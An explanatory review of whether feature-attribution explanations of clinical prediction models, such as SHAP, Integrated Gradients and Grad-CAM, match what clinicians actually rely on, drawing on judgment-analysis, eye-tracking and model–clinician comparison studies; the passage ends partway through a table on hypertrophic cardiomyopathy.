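# Do feature-based explanations of clinical AI models match what clinicians rely on?

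## What does an explanation of a clinical model show, and what should it match?

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient, such as laboratory results, a chest X-ray or a heart tracing, to estimate, for example, the chance of sepsis within a day or of cardiac arrest within minutes. Many current models are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers often attach an explanation. The usual kind is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to that one prediction. The scores are shown as a ranked list of variables for a patient record, or as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map, for an image.

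An emergency physician might open a patient's record and find a sepsis risk of 60%, with a short list below it that puts high lactate first and low blood pressure second. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen.) The physician was already worried, mostly because the patient had low blood pressure and seemed confused. The list partly matches these reasons, so the physician may trust the number a little more. Whether the match justifies any extra trust depends on how the software produced the list.

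In April 2024 the FDA (2024), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised one such tool for marketing. The Sepsis ImmunoScore uses up to 22 inputs from the health record to produce a risk score and assign the patient to one of four risk categories. Its display breaks the score down by patient parameter, according to CLP's trade-press report *Software for Rapid Sepsis Diagnosis Gets FDA De Novo Marketing Authorization*. Innolitics's summary of the regulatory file lists a reproducibility test of the tool's SHAP values, which are feature attributions based on game theory. On an agreement scale with a maximum of 1, the ten leading features scored above 0.90 and the others above 0.75, except for temperature, which scored above 0.5. These results are reassuring, but a reproducible explanation can still misdescribe the model or seem odd to clinicians.

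### Why clinicians see explanations at all

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) presents arguments for and against requiring explanations in intensive care. Doctors are responsible for their decisions and reluctant to act on a number they cannot explain. In one survey of intensive care staff, 71% doubted or were unsure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions. Explanations can also expose mistakes. One model of hospital deaths relied on whether a priest had visited, which would mislead staff as soon as visiting habits changed. The arguments against requiring explanations are that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and that explanations produced after the fact are approximations that may rely on different features from the model's own. Explanations may also make staff worse at catching large errors.

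*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists published in August 2026, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but that its individual right to an explanation does not cover medical devices. The Act does not name a method for achieving this transparency, and its high-risk obligations for AI inside medical devices do not start until August 2028.

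*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and half of the ten were still in residency. Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes and centered on a hypothetical case. In the intensive care case, an alarm warns of an imminent cardiac arrest that the clinician had not suspected. In the emergency department case, a triage model classifies a patient who looks well as high-risk.

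Four of the ten clinicians described explainability as knowing "the variables that have derived the decision of the model". All of them thought knowing what drove a prediction would help them decide whether to order tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. They also wanted to know how certain the model was, and the intensive care staff wanted to see which change in the patient had triggered the prediction. Examples of similar past patients appealed much less when time was short. They wanted the variables to be consistent with evidence-based practice so they could check the model against what they knew.

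This was a convenience sample of people who already knew something about machine learning, and the tools were hypothetical, so respondents were describing what they wanted, not what they had used. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, still treated these answers as the clinicians' needs that developers should meet, and feature attribution is the first item on their list.

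### How the scores come about

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Suppose the sepsis model gives a risk of 10% at baseline, 30% with high lactate only, 20% with low blood pressure only and 60% with both. Lactate's share of the rise from 10% to 60% depends on which input is added first, so the rule averages its contribution over every order.

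| Order | Lactate adds | Pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then pressure | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Pressure, then lactate | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

In general, for a set *N* of *d* inputs, the score of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

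Here *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so lactate's score is ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30. The two scores add up to 50, the full difference between the baseline and the prediction. The list doesn't show that lactate alone raises the risk by only 20 points, and the other finding alone by only 10. The other 20 points appear only when both are present, and the rule splits them evenly.

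Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scoring method meets three conditions at once: the scores sum to the prediction, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when its contribution grows. The proof does not settle what "absent" means. A model usually cannot run with an input such as lactate missing, so the software has to substitute values. It can draw lactate values from other patients regardless of everything else in the record (the interventional version), or only from patients who resemble this one on the inputs already known (the conditional version). Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions generally agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and clinical measurements rarely are.

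The scores also depend on the baseline. If the same patient is compared with someone who already has low blood pressure, lactate gets 40 points and blood pressure gets none, though the model and its 60% prediction have not changed. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, a variable's SHAP score is its weight times the distance of the patient's value from the average. A heavily weighted variable therefore drops out of the list when the patient's value is close to the average, so a doctor who sees no lactate on the list cannot conclude that the model ignores it.

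Calculating the scores exactly also takes a lot of computation. Twenty-two inputs have about 4.2 million subsets, so most software estimates the scores from a sample. However, a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

Gradient-based methods ask how steeply the output changes when an input changes slightly. The plain gradient has an obvious weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a model of one input. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit. A risk score that levels off at very high lactate would behave the same way. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

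$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores also sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. The common baseline for images is an all-black picture, so the formula gives every fully black pixel a score of zero, regardless of how it affects the prediction. This is a problem in chest radiology, where air looks dark and air in the wrong place is a finding.

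*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gradient method behind many of the heat maps in radiology. An image network produces stacks of small grids, and each grid records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last stack, weights each grid by the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to it, and adds the grids together. It then sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the diagnosis. In the networks the paper describes, the resulting map is 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the full image. On a standard chest film, each cell would be roughly 3 centimetres across.

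Perturbation-based methods change a model's input and observe how the output changes, so they need no access to the model's interior. The simplest version removes one input at a time. For the sepsis patient, this gives lactate 40 points and pressure 30, which add up to more than the 50 available because each removal also takes away the joint effect. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which alters many inputs at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. The paper opens with a clinical example in which a model predicts flu, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor decides whether to believe the prediction.

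In some neural networks, attention weights set how much each word or time point feeds into the next step of the calculation. The model already computes them, and they are easy to display as coloured highlighting. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in text models the weights did not correlate strongly with gradient scores or with the effect of leaving words out, and that quite different weights could yield nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed the conclusion, arguing that a second set of workable weights does not make the first uninformative. Still, the weights need checking before anyone treats them as a measure of influence.

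The families often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that methods often disagree because they answer different questions, not because a calculation is wrong, and the lactate example supports this. But clinicians who see a ranked list on a hospital screen are seldom told which question it answers.

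### Three different matches

What the model uses, what the explanation shows and what the clinician relies on are separate things, and any two of them may match or differ.

Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that human judgement should not be used to measure it, since anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The evidence has to come from the model, for instance from ablation, which means removing an input and measuring how much the prediction changes. They also call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of case. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure, and *Enhancing Understanding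 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral-style study of explanation methods, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what clinicians rely on or a clinical guideline. Asking doctors is the right way to assess it, but the findings they name may not be the ones that affect their decisions. Researchers can estimate which findings do from doctors' judgments over many cases.

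Model–clinician agreement does not involve the explanation. A model and a doctor may both rely on lactate regardless of what the explanation shows, and the only way to find out is to study each separately.

Plausibility is the easiest of these to observe, and people tend to treat it as evidence for the other two, but it can be evidence only once faithfulness is reasonably secure. If a faithful explanation looks wrong to a doctor, the model is using something the doctor would not. That may be a shortcut (a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease) or a real signal that doctors have not learned to read. If nobody has checked faithfulness, a sensible-looking list of features is very weak evidence about the model. Better decisions by doctors would not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful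 words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it, even though none of the highlights would show what the system relied on.

An explanation can list a plausible reason that the model does not use. Suppose a model has two inputs, lactate and whether the patient is on hourly observations, but lactate does not affect its prediction. It gives a 50% risk to any patient on hourly observations and 10% to everyone else. In the hospital's past records, half the patients were on hourly observations, and they were exactly the patients with high lactate, because nurses watch such patients more closely. The average prediction is therefore 30%. For a new patient with high lactate and hourly observations, the model predicts 50%, and SHAP divides the 20-point difference between the two inputs. In the conditional version of SHAP, knowing either input is enough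 to raise the expected prediction to 50%, so each gets 10 points. The doctor sees high lactate listed as a joint leading reason and agrees with it, even though changing the lactate would not change the prediction.

The interventional version gives lactate 0 and the observations 20. Both calculations are correct and both are called SHAP, so the doctor can't tell from the name alone which list is on the screen. Lundberg and Lee define the scores with the conditional version, then offer independence between inputs as a simplifying assumption, which leads to the interventional version.

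The same mistake can happen with images. Some models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air around it, have learned to detect the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain can lie beside the trapped air, and a coarse heat map will cover both. A radiologist who sees the pneumothorax highlighted may conclude that the model recognized it, when the model was responding to the drain. Such a model will do worst on patients who have no drain yet because they are still waiting for a diagnosis.

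## How can we find out what clinicians actually rely on?

The easiest way to find out what clinicians rely on is to ask them. A researcher might give intensive care doctors a list of variables and have them rate how much each one matters for recognising sepsis. These ratings are easy to compare with a model's explanation, which often appears on a hospital screen as a ranked list of variables. But the ratings record what doctors believe matters, and these beliefs can shift. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians rated new information as more supportive of their first diagnosis when they had started the case with a list of suggested diagnoses. The difference was only about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it is a good reason to collect ratings before doctors see the model's output.

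For images, the usual equivalent is to ask a specialist to outline the abnormality, and researchers often score heat maps against these outlines. An outline records where the finding is but leaves out whatever else helped the specialist recognise it. Radiologists who see a hazy area at the base of the left lung may then check the same place on the right, a habit that *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with eye-tracking recordings. The healthy right lung is part of the evidence, but an outline of the abnormality would not include it.

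Researchers can consult a written guideline without recruiting clinicians, and it carries the authority of the profession. It is good evidence of what clinicians should consider, but it may not specify how much weight each item should get, and clinicians may not follow it. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues asked family doctors in Plymouth about protocols for treating high cholesterol. The great majority had none or ignored the one they had.

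Researchers can also observe clinicians at work. Eye tracking records where they look, and judgment analysis uses their decisions to estimate how much each piece of information influenced them.

### Judgment analysis

The researcher writes a set of short case descriptions, called vignettes, in which the cues (the pieces of information about the patient) vary from case to case. Each clinician judges every case, for instance by giving the chance that they would prescribe a drug. The researcher then fits a regression to that one clinician's answers:

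$$Y_j=b_0+b_1x_{1j}+b_2x_{2j}+\dots+b_kx_{kj}+e_j$$

Here *Y*<sub>j</sub> is the judgment of case *j*, *x*<sub>ij</sub> is the value of cue *i* in that case, *b*<sub>i</sub> is how far the judgment moves when the cue rises by one unit, and *e*<sub>j</sub> is whatever the equation fails to predict. Cues come in different units, so the researcher rescales each coefficient by the spread of the cue and the spread of the judgments:

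$$\beta_i=b_i\,\frac{SD(x_i)}{SD(Y)}$$

Suppose a doctor's sepsis rating rises by 6 points for each extra unit of lactate. If the standard deviation across the vignettes is 2 units for lactate and 20 points for the ratings, lactate's cue weight is 6 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.6. For yes-or-no judgments, cue weights can be estimated with logistic regression. Much like ablation of a model, this method infers what the doctor relies on from how their judgments change with the inputs.

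*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* (Brehaut, Poses and colleagues, 2007), a Canadian study plan, shows how researchers choose the cases. One of its surveys, on antibiotics for sore throat, varies eight cues across 16 vignettes. The candidate cues include signs that predict a streptococcal infection, such as fever and tender lymph nodes, and details that do not, such as the patient's occupation. If each cue had two values, there would be 256 possible patients, but a well-chosen set of 16 is enough to separate the main effects of all eight cues. If a doctor's decisions follow the patient's occupation, the analysis will then show a weight for occupation, whether or not the doctor would report using it.

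Cue weights share some of the weaknesses of feature attributions. They depend on the range of cases the doctors are shown. The Plymouth doctors saw cholesterol levels only between 6.5 and 8.0 mmol/L, and a wider range would probably have given cholesterol a larger weight even if the doctors had judged in the same way. The regression also describes only the pattern of a doctor's answers, so two doctors could reason quite differently and end up with the same weights.

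Researchers can fit the same regression to what later happened to the patients, with the outcome in place of the doctor's judgment. This gives the weights that best predict the outcome, and putting the two regressions side by side is the idea of the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in the 1950s. The cues sit in the middle like a lens, with the patient's true state on one side and the clinician's judgment on the other. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the equation that connects them:

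$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The clinician's accuracy, *r*<sub>a</sub>, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. *R*<sub>e</sub> is how well the cues predict the outcome, and *R*<sub>s</sub> is how well they predict the clinician's judgments, which measures consistency. *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it equals 1 when the clinician's weights are proportional to the weights that best predict the outcome. *C* covers any agreement that the two weighted sums miss, and is usually small, about 0.08 on average. If *R*<sub>e</sub> and *R*<sub>s</sub> are both 0.8 and *C* is zero, even a clinician with perfect weights has an accuracy of only 0.64.

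The features clinicians rely on may predict the outcome poorly. In one study included in Kaufmann and colleagues' analysis, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, from 193 biopsy slides. Their judgments had a correlation of −0.001 with how long the patients survived. A regression could still have recovered the features the pathologists relied on.

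Few vignette studies check clinicians' decisions against an outside standard. *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement* (Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 30 studies that used decisions on vignettes to infer how much weight clinicians gave each cue, typically with six or seven cues and about 25 cases. Only six compared the decisions with a guideline, patient data or a clinical study. Twenty did not adjust for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other, an omission that can make a chance effect look significant.

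### Nurses judging who will deteriorate

Yang and Thompson (2016) report one of the more thorough comparisons in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*. They recruited 34 experienced nurses, averaging 12 years in practice, and 63 student nurses. Each person read 25 cases from the records of real emergency admissions and decided whether the patient was at risk of acute deterioration. The cases gave five cues from a national guideline: systolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiration rate, temperature and level of consciousness. The study classed patients as truly at risk if they had later died, needed resuscitation or gone to intensive care.

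Yang and Thompson used simple correlations instead of regression coefficients. To calculate how much weight a nurse gave each cue, they took the absolute value of the correlation between that cue and the nurse's judgments, then divided it by the sum of the absolute values for all five cues, so that each nurse's weights added up to 1. They did the same with the correlations between the cues and the outcomes.

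| Cue | Nurses' median weight on paper cases | Weight for predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 0.275 | 0.320 |
| Heart rate | 0.265 | 0.248 |
| Consciousness | 0.245 | 0.301 |
| Temperature | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.057 | 0.079 |

The nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, respiration rate and systolic pressure, and too much to heart rate and especially temperature. All five differences were statistically significant. They then judged the same cases presented on a computerised mannequin that breathed, moaned and was connected to a bedside monitor. The weights they gave hardly changed, except that the weight for heart rate no longer differed significantly from its weight in predicting the outcome.

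It is unclear how far to trust these gaps, because the cues were not independent. A nurse who attends only to breathing will seem to use heart rate too if patients who breathe fast also tend to have a fast pulse. Conditional SHAP has the same problem when it assigns importance to lactate in a model that doesn't use it. Correlation with other cues may explain some of temperature's weight. In a regression on all the nurses' paper-case answers together, heart rate, respiration rate and consciousness predicted the judgments well, with an area under the curve of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding temperature and blood pressure left the area at 0.90.

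An earlier analysis of the same nurses by Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements*, used logistic regression and had to leave out consciousness, which overlapped too much with the other cues to give stable results. There, respiration rate had an average weight of 0.573 in the nurses' paper-case judgments and 0.592 in the outcome model, so the shortfall nearly disappears. The nurses also differed from one another, and only 62 of the 97 gave respiration rate the most weight. Both analyses used only 20 different patients, because five of the 25 cases were repeats. It seems safe to conclude that breathing, pulse and consciousness drove most of the nurses' judgments, but how much they over- or underweighted each cue is much less certain.

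Researchers can avoid overlapping cues by inventing patients, as Evans and colleagues did, but some invented patients will look odd to clinicians, who may judge them differently than usual. Real cases keep the natural combinations of cues, which makes the weights harder to separate. With either kind of case, it is unclear how well answers on paper represent practice. The nurses' judgments correlated with the outcomes at 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the mannequin, and the experienced nurses did no better than the students in either setting. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, nine rheumatologists judged paper versions of their patients much as they had judged the patients themselves, but family doctors' answers to vignettes did not correlate significantly with how often they actually referred people.

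### Do doctors know their own weights?

Evans and colleagues tested whether doctors can report their cue weights accurately, which would make the regressions unnecessary. They studied 35 family doctors deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer, with 13 cues per patient, and clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe. The cues varied almost independently, with no correlation as high as 0.20. Straight afterwards, the doctors rated how much each cue had affected their decisions.

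| Cue | Doctors whose prescribing it significantly increased (of 33) | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 28 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 16 | 27 |
| High blood pressure | 7 | 27 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 |
| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 6 | 28 |

Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but less reliable when they said they had used one. Some of the gap between reported and detected use is statistical, because a small but real influence can fall short of significance in 130 cases. That can hardly explain the result for family history, which 31 doctors said they had used but which detectably raised prescribing for only seven. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew these risk factors mattered but could not weigh so many at once.

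Clare Harries, one of the researchers, then investigated what the doctors' ratings reflected, if not their decisions. For her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), she had 30 of the doctors judge another 100 cases with every cue hidden until the doctor chose to open it. They typically opened about six of the 13 cues per case, but on average only four had a significant influence on a doctor's decisions. Harries then compared these records with the importance ratings from the earlier session. She left out ten doctors whose prescribing pattern had changed between the sessions and one whose decisions the regression fitted poorly. For the other 19, the ratings matched what the doctors had looked at more closely than what had influenced their decisions. The average correlation was 0.65 with how often the doctor opened each cue and 0.46 with the cue's weight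 in the decisions.

Another possible explanation is that a doctor might consider the patient's attitude only after deciding that the drug was medically justified. Attitude would then matter a great deal in a few cases but have a small weight overall, and the doctor would be right to call it important. Harries tested whether the mismatch came from forcing a weighted sum onto decisions of this kind and concluded that it did not. She also rejected the explanation that doctors know their weights but cannot put them into numbers. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes a related experiment in which 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised the policy they had stated no better than the one the researchers had calculated from their decisions.

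All of this evidence comes from family doctors in one part of England in the 1990s, judging drug prescriptions on a screen, so it may not apply to an intensivist watching a monitor. But it gives a reason to expect that clinicians asked to rank the variables they rely on will include some they don't use. If an explanation lists three variables and the doctors name eight, the doctors may be describing their own decisions inaccurately.

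### What eye tracking can tell

A radiologist cannot easily judge an X-ray one cue at a time, so researchers have turned to eye movements. Lee and colleagues wanted gaze recordings to train a model that writes reports. They analysed 41 frontal chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read and described while a device tracked their gaze. The average correlation between two radiologists' gaze positions was 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so one radiologist's position predicts only about a third of the variation in another's.

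The same data can also make radiologists' gaze patterns seem almost identical. Lee and colleagues made a smooth map of where each radiologist looked on each X-ray, then compared the maps for the same X-ray. The average similarity between radiologists was above 90%. These maps discard the order of looking and most of the fine detail. When they divided the films into a grid of 16 squares, the four in the middle, over the lungs and heart, consistently received the most attention. Every radiologist spends time on the lungs and heart on every chest film, so any two maps will overlap heavily. The 90% figure would be more informative next to the similarity between maps from two different patients. A heat map that only highlighted the middle of the chest might also score well against such smooth maps.

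A deeper limitation of gaze recordings is that they do not show why the radiologist looked at a spot. Pham, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis*, tried to label each fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one spot) with the finding the radiologist had in mind. They labelled the same recordings in three ways because they could not rule out any of three accounts of how radiologists search. If radiologists work through a mental checklist, a fixation belongs to the finding they are checking. If they look around for anything unusual, it could belong to any finding they have not finished describing. They might also scan the whole film and then concentrate on one problem at a time. A radiologist who glances at the edge of the heart may therefore be checking the heart's size, looking for fluid beside it or looking for nothing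 in particular.

Even when we know the purpose, a radiologist may look at a region without relying on it. For example, a radiologist may study a shadow for several seconds, decide that it is a nipple and report the film as normal. Long looks can be a sign of difficulty, while an obvious fracture may take a fraction of a second to see. Radiologists also take in things through peripheral vision that they never look at directly. The clearest evidence comes from Harries's doctors, who also looked at more than they used. The equivalent test for images would be to alter the region and see whether the radiologist's diagnosis changes.

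### Which clinician?

Disagreement among clinicians complicates all five methods. Evans and colleagues measured how far their doctors agreed on which patients most needed the drug, and found agreement of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.23 between pairs of doctors. A model that copied one doctor perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.23 with the others on average, and a researcher who tested it against another doctor would call it a poor match.

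Averaging the weights across doctors may not show what individual doctors rely on. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 11 of the 33 doctors were significantly less likely to prescribe for smokers, three were more likely and 19 showed no clear effect. Some of the doctors who held back thought the drug would be wasted on a smoker, and others hoped to use it as an incentive to quit. The average weight for smoking was −0.09, which implies a slight reluctance to prescribe for smokers, but most of the doctors showed no detectable reluctance and a minority showed much more.

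Clinicians also do not always judge the same case the same way. When the nurses saw five of the paper cases a second time, their two sets of answers correlated at 0.78. In *Clinical judgement analysis*, Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues found that rheumatologists each had their own way of assessing whether a patient's arthritis had changed, and that some applied it so inconsistently that they disagreed even with colleagues whose approach was similar.

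A score for agreement with "the clinician" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well clinicians agree with each other on the same measure. Lee and colleagues report both for their gaze maps. The model's similarity to each of two radiologists was 0.89, and the similarity between the two radiologists was 0.94. Depending on the task, an explanation that scores 0.5 may agree with a doctor about as well as another doctor would, or much less well.

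The clinicians must also answer the same question as the model. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, family doctors in Ireland assessed patients with chronic low back pain. They gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging case severity, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. A model that predicts sepsis within a day should be compared with doctors making the same prediction, because doctors judging how ill the patient is now may rely on different things.

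## Do the variables an explanation ranks highest match those clinicians rank highest?

Models built on patient records use vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses and history. Clinicians know what each of these means, so researchers can easily put an explanation's ranked list beside a clinician's. Judging whether the two lists match is harder, because researchers use several scores, and the same two lists can match well on one score and poorly on another.

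### Scoring the match

Suppose an explanation of a sepsis model and an intensive care doctor rank the same five variables.

| Variable | Explanation's rank | Doctor's rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Respiration rate | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Heart rate | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Top-*k* overlap is the share of the first *k* variables that the two lists have in common. Both top threes include lactate and respiration rate, so the top-three overlap is 2/3. This is close to the average for random rankings, which is *k*/*n* for *n* variables, or 0.6 here. With five variables, any two top threes share at least one variable, and random ones share at least two 70% of the time.

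Spearman's rank correlation takes the whole order into account:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 16}{5\times 24}=0.2$$

*d*<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of variable *i*. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and a random order of five variables would give a correlation of 0.2 or more 39% of the time. Age accounts for 9 of the 16 in the sum of squared differences. If we leave age out and rank the other four variables again, the correlation rises to 0.8, so the lists agree well on those four.

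Rank agreement is a stricter score that counts only the variables in exactly the same position in both rankings. It is zero here, even though three of the five variables are only one place apart. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, dropped this score on the advice of their clinical collaborator, because vital signs depend on one another so much that a swap between two of them means little.

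Two lists can also contain the same variables but differ on whether each one raises or lowers the risk. Agreement on direction is the share of the variables appearing in both top lists that push the prediction the same way in each. Suppose the explanation shows this patient's lactate and respiration rate both raising the risk, while the doctor finds the lactate worrying and the respiration rate reassuring. Agreement on direction is then 1/2, which is what random guessing would give on average.

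### Children with pneumonia

In *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used 8,464 admissions to a Taiwanese hospital to build a model that predicts whether a child will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model was very accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.99. Three paediatricians, with between 5 and more than 20 years of experience, rated the importance of the model's features on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the average ratings with the model's SHAP ranking.

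The top five features by SHAP were lowest pulse rate, peak temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The physicians' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. Only cardiovascular disease was on both lists. The two top-ten lists had three features in common, which were cardiovascular disease, lowest systolic blood pressure and neuropsychological disease.

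Judged by the number of shared features, the agreement is barely distinguishable from chance, although Liu and colleagues took it as support for the model. The model had up to 41 features, and two lists of ten drawn at random from 41 would share 2.4 features on average and at least three nearly half the time.

The disagreement may be partly an artefact too. The SHAP ranking averages the size of each feature's score over all the children, so a rare condition gets a low rank even if it greatly changes the predicted risk for the few who have it. Suppose immunodeficiency affects 2% of children and raises the predicted risk by 20 points, while pulse rate typically shifts it by 3 points. Immunodeficiency's average score would be about 0.8 points, well below pulse rate's. A physician asked to rate immunodeficiency probably pictures a child who has it. Liu and colleagues suggest another reason, that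 doctors manage children with immunodeficiency so proactively that fewer need early intensive care.

### Blinded ratings for intensive care patients

In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, Rongali, Rose and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison. They trained a neural network called CLOUT to predict death from the records of 7,537 intensive care patients, then ranked its features by removing one diagnosis, drug or abnormal laboratory result at a time (ablation). They chose 30 features from the top, middle and bottom of the rankings, so that some were features the model hardly used. Five physicians scored these from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance without knowing CLOUT's rankings or the purpose of the scoring.

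Twelve of the 30 features came from the record of a single patient. For these, the researchers correlated each physician's scores with the other physicians' scores and with each model's weights.

| Physicians compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each other | 0.71 |
| CLOUT | 0.58 |
| RETAIN, an earlier neural network | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.52 |

CLOUT agreed with the physicians somewhat less than they agreed with each other. One physician accounts for much of the gap. This physician gave encephalopathy (a disturbance of brain function) and lactulose enemas a 2, while the other four scored both at 4 or more. Without this physician, CLOUT's average agreement rises to 0.68.

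The paper's tests do not show that physicians agreed significantly more with CLOUT than with logistic regression, although its abstract says they did. The tests compared each model's agreement with physicians to the agreement among physicians, and only logistic regression fell significantly short. The difference between the two models was only 0.06, and a correlation of 0.58 based on 12 features has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.87.

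The other 18 features came from a ranking averaged over all patients, and for these the correlations with the physicians' scores were negative: −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results. Rongali and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of many severe conditions. Immunodeficiency posed the same problem in the pneumonia study. It seems much fairer to compare a physician's ratings with an explanation for one patient than with an average over thousands.

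Both studies measured what physicians believe is important, not what affects their decisions. In Harries's thesis, the correlation between the two averaged 0.46, so a model that weighted the cues exactly as one of those family doctors did would typically have correlated only about 0.46 with that doctor's own ratings. CLOUT's 0.58 is not low by that standard, but it is weak evidence that CLOUT and the physicians rely on the same information.

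### Experts judging the direction of an effect

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a genetic disease that thickens the heart muscle. Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022), in *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, used records of 2,318 patients and relatives from Florence to predict six measures of the disease ten years ahead. They turned the model's SHAP explanations into statements that a feature would make a measure rise or fall. Thirteen experts, with an average of 16 years' experience, studied ten patients and marked each statement true or false. The experts also made their own forecasts on a seven-step scale, so the researchers could compare their errors with the model's.

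| Measure predicted | Average agreement with the statements | Features most experts accepted | Model's error | Experts' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms (NYHA class) | 0.73 | 4 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Left ventricle diameter, relaxed | 0.52 | 4 of 6 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Share of blood pumped out per beat | 0.49 | 2 of 5 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Left atrium volume | 0.48 | 3 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
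| Left ventricle diameter, contracted | 0.47 | 3 of 7 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| Left atrium diameter | 0.36 | 1 of 6 | 1.70 | 1.69 |

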